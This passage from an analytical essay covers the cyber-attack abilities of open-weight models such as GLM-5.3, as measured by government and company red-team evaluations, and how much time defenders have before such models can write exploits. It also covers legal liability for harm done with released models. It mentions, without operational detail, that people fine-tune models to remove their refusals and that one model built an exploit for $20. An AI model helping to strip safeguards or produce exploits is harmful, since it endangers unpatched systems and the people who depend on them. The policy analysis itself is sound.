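AISI puts less weight on the network result because it ran fewer tests of this kind. When a model stopped partway through an attack, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Kimi K3 had already narrowed this part of the gap by late July. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

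CAISI combines several tests of differing difficulty into a single ability score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, the stronger one should solve about 91% of them. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the longer estimate, based on Epoch's own combination of tests. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because different tests measure different skills.

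The lag between closed and open models can shrink while the difference in their abilities stays the same. Suppose the length of the attacks that closed models can complete doubles every eight months, and open models are eight months behind. Closed models can then complete attacks twice as long as open models can. If the doubling time and the lag both fall to four months, that difference stays the same, but defenders have half as much time to prepare. Testing and installing a patch still takes as long as it did before.

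### The window after Mythos Preview

If Z.ai released the weights around 28 August, two weeks after its announcement, defenders had a little under five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April before an open-weight model came close to matching it.

That answer depends on exploit writing being the ability that matters. On Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 only matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so defenders still had time in August. Irregular's results also suggest that open models had further to go before they could carry out whole attacks reliably. An organisation that fears criminals exploiting a flaw in its browser had less time to prepare than one that fears an AI taking over its network unaided.

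In the earlier example of a repair that took 134 days, a defender who started on 7 April would have finished nine days before the weights came out. A defender who depended on an overworked volunteer and needed 210 days would have finished more than two months after the release. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but as far as Anthropic knew, most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched in November.

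### Real attacks and forecasts of attacks

Anthropic, CAISI and Irregular tested GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, so their results do not show that anyone has used it in a real attack. In August, Axios reported a real case in which, according to researchers at the security company Dream, someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios does not name the model, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the case is not clear evidence of harm from open weights. It also became public before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

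Much of the public alarm consists of forecasts. In April, Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase within months. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* predicts that criminals will manage teams of hacking agents on private machines, checking on them only occasionally. Saxe notes that Anthropic has already documented attackers working in roughly this way. These predictions are plausible because they extend methods that criminals already use, but they do not show that anyone has used GLM-5.3 in this way.

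Anthropic could document those attackers because they used its service, but private use of GLM-5.3 leaves no such records. If criminals had used open-weight models in 100 attacks, and investigators had a 2% chance of identifying the model in each, there would be a 13% chance that they identified it in none. A lack of named cases is therefore weak evidence that little harm has occurred. It is equally weak evidence of hidden harm, because harmless use would also produce no named cases.

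Some misuse of GLM-5.3 may be easier to detect because most criminals would have to rent the hardware to run it. At one byte each, the model's 753 billion weights need at least ten data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. But Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and GLM-5.3 Flash is less than half the size of the full model. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page also showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though automated requests inflate such counts.

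### Defensive uses of the GLM models

The best-documented defensive use of these models is still Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2. Z.ai makes a much larger claim, that its models, working with security teams in China, found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, after experts had reviewed the results and removed duplicates. My Big Plunge reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high. At the time of the announcement, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 of the flaws, about 2%, and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. This is a normal precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the claim, as was the case with Anthropic's claims in April.

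Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 for some defensive work. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. This took about a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders as well as attackers, but conclude that it significantly increases what malicious users can do.

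The same test shows why it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. An attacker could have exploited the flaws immediately, before the maintainer had repaired them.

### Operators, volunteers and countries without early access

In the cheapest attack in Anthropic's study, a researcher gave GLM-5.3 Flash published information about two flaws, and the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours. The attack cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of the researcher's time. Attacks like this mostly threaten people who have not installed the patches, including operators of medical and industrial equipment that is slow to update. The patients and workers who depend on that equipment are also at risk, though they have no say in the matter.

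Checking the model's findings takes up volunteer maintainers' time. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the CyberGym study produced 759 crashes, which people had to sort by hand to confirm nine previously unknown flaws, or about 84 crashes per flaw. At ten minutes per crash, a volunteer would spend 14 hours finding one real problem before starting to repair it. Z.ai had experts review its findings, but nobody can require this of everyone who downloads the model and runs it on a popular project. A well-meaning user could easily cause a maintainer more work than an attacker does.

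Project Glasswing reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and Z.ai worked with security teams in China before launching GLM-5.3. A hospital in a country that neither programme reached faced the same attackers with no head start. The fairness argument for open weights is strongest here, because the hospital's government can download GLM-5.3 without anyone's approval, and no foreign government can take it away. It can also be cheaper to use. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 for each task it could solve reliably, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the government would still need the machines, the staff to run them and people to install the patches, and countries left out of such programmes may well be short of all three.

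An article in Lawfare argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own systems and the private sector's, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". This is right for GLM-5.3, which nobody can withdraw, but it is still worth trying to keep closed models from criminals, even for a short time. Another two or three months would have helped defenders who were still behind in August a good deal, as well as the volunteers whose fixes they were waiting for.

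## Who is legally answerable when a released model does harm

Suppose a company publishes a language model for anyone to download. An anonymous developer fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses to write scams, then uploads that version to a public hosting site. A criminal in another country downloads it, uses it to write weeks of fluent messages posing as a pensioner's bank, and persuades her to transfer €40,000. To get the money back through the courts, she has to find someone she can sue, prove that their conduct caused her loss, and collect what the court awards. She will probably fail at one or more of these steps, whichever party in the chain she pursues.

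### The pensioner's claim, party by party

Fraud is a civil wrong as well as a crime, so the victim has a strong claim against the criminal. But she doesn't know who he is, and he has probably moved the money somewhere a court cannot reach.

The victim could ask a court to order the hosting site to reveal what it knows about the person who modified the model, which may be only a throwaway email address. Even if she found a name, she would still have to prove that the criminal used this version of the model, and scam messages carry no reliable trace of the software that produced them.

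The company that hosts a model can be found and has assets, but the law partly shields it from liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, though it is unsettled whether that covers model weights. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) protects a host from liability unless it knows of illegal content and fails to act. Publishing a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests is usually legal, so a complaint about one may not oblige the host to act.

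The original developer is the easiest party to find. Its licence probably disclaims all liability, but a disclaimer binds only people who accept the licence, and the pensioner never did. Her main difficulty is proving causation. Courts usually begin by asking whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is the question of marginal risk applied to one victim. If the criminal could have used any of five similar models, the developer can argue that withholding this one would not have prevented her loss.

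| Party | Can she sue? | Can she prove causation? | Could she collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Yes, if someone identifies him | Yes | Rarely |
| Modifier | Only after learning their name | With difficulty | Doubtful |
| Hosting site | The law mostly shields it | With difficulty | Yes |
| Original developer | Perhaps | With great difficulty | Yes, if courts in its country cooperate |

To win, she would have to overcome all of these obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that her lawyer sees a 30% chance of proving which model the criminal used, a 20% chance of persuading a court that the developer owed her a duty of care, and a 50% chance of showing that the fraud would otherwise have failed. She then has a 3% chance of winning, and a claim for €40,000 is worth €1,200 before legal costs. Few lawyers would take the case. Expecting to pay 3% of the harm would not deter a developer either.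 In the two-period example, the developer preferred waiting to publishing only if it expected to bear more than two thirds of the harm.

Her bank is more likely to compensate her. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's companies sharing the cost. The rule does not cover payments sent abroad, but victims do not have to show who or what wrote the messages. It also moves the cost to banks and their customers, who had no say in the model's release.

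### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under rules from 1985, which do not clearly apply to software.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if the product is so complex that proof is excessively difficult. This would help a patient injured by a medical device that runs on an AI model.

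The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help the pensioner. A woman whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image could claim only if she suffered one of the covered harms. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its own lost data.

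The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion should cover a university that posts a model for other researchers, but it may not cover a company's free model, because a company can give something away as part of its business. Courts have not yet decided whether publishing free weights to attract customers to a paid service is commercial.

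Some open-weight models may not count as open-source software. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, note that the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 prohibits certain uses and requires the largest companies to get separate permission. Both terms conflict with the standard definition of open source. A developer might therefore lose the exemption by restricting misuse in its licence, but keep it by allowing all uses.

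A firm that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, and the non-commercial developer is not. If a home-care robot runs on a university's free model and an error in the model causes the robot to injure someone, the injured person can sue the company that sold the robot. It is sensible for the company to bear the cost of such accidents, because it chose the model, could have tested it and can buy insurance. But the criminal who wrote to the pensioner sold her nothing, and no product warranty or safety standard was meant to cover his use of the model.

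### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act regulates developers in advance but does not give victims a right to sue for damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model. Developers of open models are exempt from this requirement if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and they publish its weights and information about its design and use.

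Developers lose this relief if their model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. CFG explains that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Act's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to downstream users.

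Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider with their own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's refusals might take 10²⁰, so the anonymous modifier in the pensioner's case would fall short by a factor of more than 30,000. The threshold is a reasonable way to identify people who have built something new, but it works poorly for those who have made an existing model dangerous.

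### American negligence law and the criminal's choice

An American victim would probably start with negligence, which is mostly state law. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. Courts seldom require anyone to protect strangers from criminals, and they are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

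Even if a court found a duty, the developer could argue that the criminal's act was a superseding cause, meaning one that breaks the chain of causation. For example, a driver who leaves a car unlocked is not normally liable for a robbery that a thief later commits with it.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because the crime was likely. The criminal's act does not then excuse the defendant. For example, someone who gives a loaded gun to a man threatening to shoot his neighbour cannot put all the blame on the man.

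A victim could argue that a developer takes the same kind of risk if it releases a model after its own tests showed that the model could write working cyberattacks. The argument is plausible, but it means that the more thoroughly a developer tests and the more it publishes, the more evidence it gives people who may sue it. Courts can reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself.

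Courts could also relax the requirement to prove causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her a tumour, but she did not know which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. But those companies had all made the drug to the same formula, whereas generative models differ, and download counts would be a poor guide to each model's share of the frauds committed with these models.

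Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open developers should face the same standards as everyone else, including under negligence law. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, would exempt research on four conditions: the institution is a non-profit; its main purpose is science; its licences forbid commercial use and require users to share their changes on the same terms; and only verified researchers at non-profits get access. Because of the last condition, a university that wanted this exemption could not release its model openly.

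### SB 1047 and responsibility for modified copies

In 2024 California's legislature tried to define how far developers should be responsible for altered copies of their models. Its bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that these models and copies of them did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

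Under the bill, a modified copy would have remained the original developer's responsibility unless the modifier had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who only removed a model's refusals would therefore not have taken on that responsibility. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the final version applied this only to copies they controlled. The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill, which gave victims no new right to sue.

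Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the largest developers should be required to do the safety testing they had already promised. A developer can test a model before anyone else has it and knows that people will try to remove the safeguards. Reasonable care also doesn't require a guarantee that a model will cause no harm, so a developer that had tested its model properly could have defended itself even if someone later misused a copy.

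Opponents included Meta, OpenAI and the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Li argued that developers would stop publishing models if they had to answer for what other people did with them, and that universities and small companies would suffer most. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate applications instead of the technology.

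Ng's comparison works for most uses of most models. But a very capable model might supply expertise that an attacker lacks, whereas a motor adds little to what a bomb-maker already knows. Li's objection is harder to answer, because even a careful developer can't control copies it has published. A cautious company might well have decided that keeping its weights private was the only safe course.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The criticism was fair. The bill would not have covered Stable Diffusion, which cost far less than $100 million to train, or the pensioner's €40,000 loss.

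### State laws after the veto

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers open-weight models but does not make the developer answerable for modified copies. A company could honestly disclose a danger, publish the weights and still comply. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 takes a similar approach.

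Other states have had mixed success. A Utah bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds failed in the state senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original.

A revenue threshold protects small developers from costs they cannot afford, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A company that gives its best model away may earn less than $500 million and so avoid the heaviest duties, even though it has less control over misuse than a richer company that sells access.

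### Washington at the end of 2026

Congress still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main House proposals resemble California's.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft Great American AI Act, which appeared in June. The act would require the largest developers to hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, which would exclude ordinary fraud, however common.

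Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. But it would keep generally applicable law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A victim could therefore probably still sue for negligence. Trahan is rewriting the bill so that stronger state laws survive.

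The next Congress may go further, since Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a business leaders' group that wants AI liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The government would be able to halt a closed model at any time, but an open one only before release.

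The Trump administration has meanwhile left open-weight models out of its own testing programme. Officials told American AI companies on 4 August that the programme would not apply to Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

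The exemption has little legal effect, because the tests are voluntary and the US government could hardly make Z.ai take them. The government can also test Chinese models once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. But the exemption leaves out the models for which testing before release is most valuable, since their developers cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

Congress has concentrated on competition with China. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced on 1 September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A hostile commentary from Chinese state media, Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, calls this a double standard. The criticism has some merit, because anyone can remove an American model's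 refusals too. Public warnings might help a company choose a supplier, but they would not compensate anyone. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls work on transfers that a government can still prevent. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic cut off access to two hosted models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the order relied on the department's power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. It also says that treating access to a model as an export was new. The government could try to use the same powers to stop an American company from publishing weights, though the company might sue. The government could not retrieve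 weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that they excluded published weights. They also excluded closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, measured by training operations. Publishing a more powerful model anywhere in the world would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the controls, and rescinded them in November 2026.

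Under the replacement rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but GLM-5.3 runs on about ten H100s, so the rule hardly affects anyone misusing that model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

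China may do more than the United States to limit Chinese open weights. On 16 October it proposed export controls on advanced AI models and, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), required exporters to register such transfers at once. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists the reported thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. GLM-5.3 is well below the size threshold, but its ranking might bring it within the rules.

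The Chinese controls would mostly not cover hosted services. If the final rules keep that distinction, Chinese developers will have a reason to sell access to their best models while keeping the weights in China. The controls seem aimed at protecting Chinese technology, so any safety benefit to people in other countries would be incidental.

### Proposals to move the cost back to developers

The law could hold developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm without proof of carelessness, as people who use explosives do in many places. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed this for AI, along with extra damages for conduct that risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. A developer that expected to pay would have a reason to test its models, release them in stages and withhold any that were too dangerous.

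But the victim would still have to show which model caused the harm, and the developer would have to be able to pay. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $50 million, so its expected payment is at most $500,000, or 0.5% of the expected harm.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available to pay claims, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect a model before release. Nuclear power provides a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers.

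That system works with fewer than a hundred licensed reactors whose owners are known. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and an anonymous modifier will not buy a policy. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on, and one model could cause losses in thousands of places at once. They might refuse to cover the worst outcomes, or charge premiums only the largest companies could afford. If so, the requirement would effectively ban universities and volunteers from releasing models.

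A compensation fund could pay victims without requiring them to identify the model that harmed them. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using money from all motor insurers. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, perhaps with higher contributions from those that publish more dangerous models.

This proposal would help the pensioner most. Its weakness is deterrence, because careful developers would pay for careless ones unless contributions closely matched risk. Someone would also have to decide which harms qualify. It would be strange to compensate the victim of a scam written by a model but not the victim of an identical scam written by a person. A fund for all victims of online fraud would avoid this, but AI companies could reasonably object to paying for crimes that did not involve AI.

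Developers could use licence conditions to require modifiers to identify themselves, keep the safeguards and pay for the harm their versions cause. Meta's licence already restricts how people may use its models, and Nobel and colleagues note that a version called badLlama, which removes all the safeguards, plausibly breaches it. The licence did not stop the modifier from making that version. CFG also cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. Conditions may influence companies that want to stay within the law, but they give someone planning a fraud little reason to comply.

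A law could require sites that host models to verify who uploads powerful modified models, respond to complaints, and remove versions that people advertise for crime. The earlier finding that three accounts made 52% of a large set of repackaged uncensored models suggests that even modest checks could have some effect.

Sites might respond to strict rules by removing too much. Investigators and safety testers sometimes need a model without refusals, as Hugging Face found when hosted models would not analyse an attack on the company. Strict rules could also push uploaders towards file-sharing networks, where there is no company to complain to. A duty to act on specific evidence of criminal use would be easier to defend than a duty to judge every upload in advance.

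### Non-profits at home and developers abroad

All these proposals most affect the people a court can easily reach. An American court can easily reach the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, but its judgment would be hard to enforce against Z.ai in China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and wants the US government to support safer American ones. If liability ended non-commercial release in America and Europe, criminals could use Chinese models instead, and scientists would lose the models whose training data and code are most open to inspection.

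The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a reward instead of a penalty. AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after an independent evaluation of the risks. This might produce better-tested releases, but it would leave victims without compensation. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model.

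Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by making businesses liable if they profit from a model in the lawmakers' jurisdiction, whether they host it for customers or build it into a product. A firm in Frankfurt or Chicago that sells a service based on GLM-5.3 has assets and can buy insurance, wherever the model came from. Researchers could go on publishing, and American and Chinese models would face the same rule. This rule would not help the pensioner, because the criminal ran the model himself. She would still depend on her bank or a public fund.
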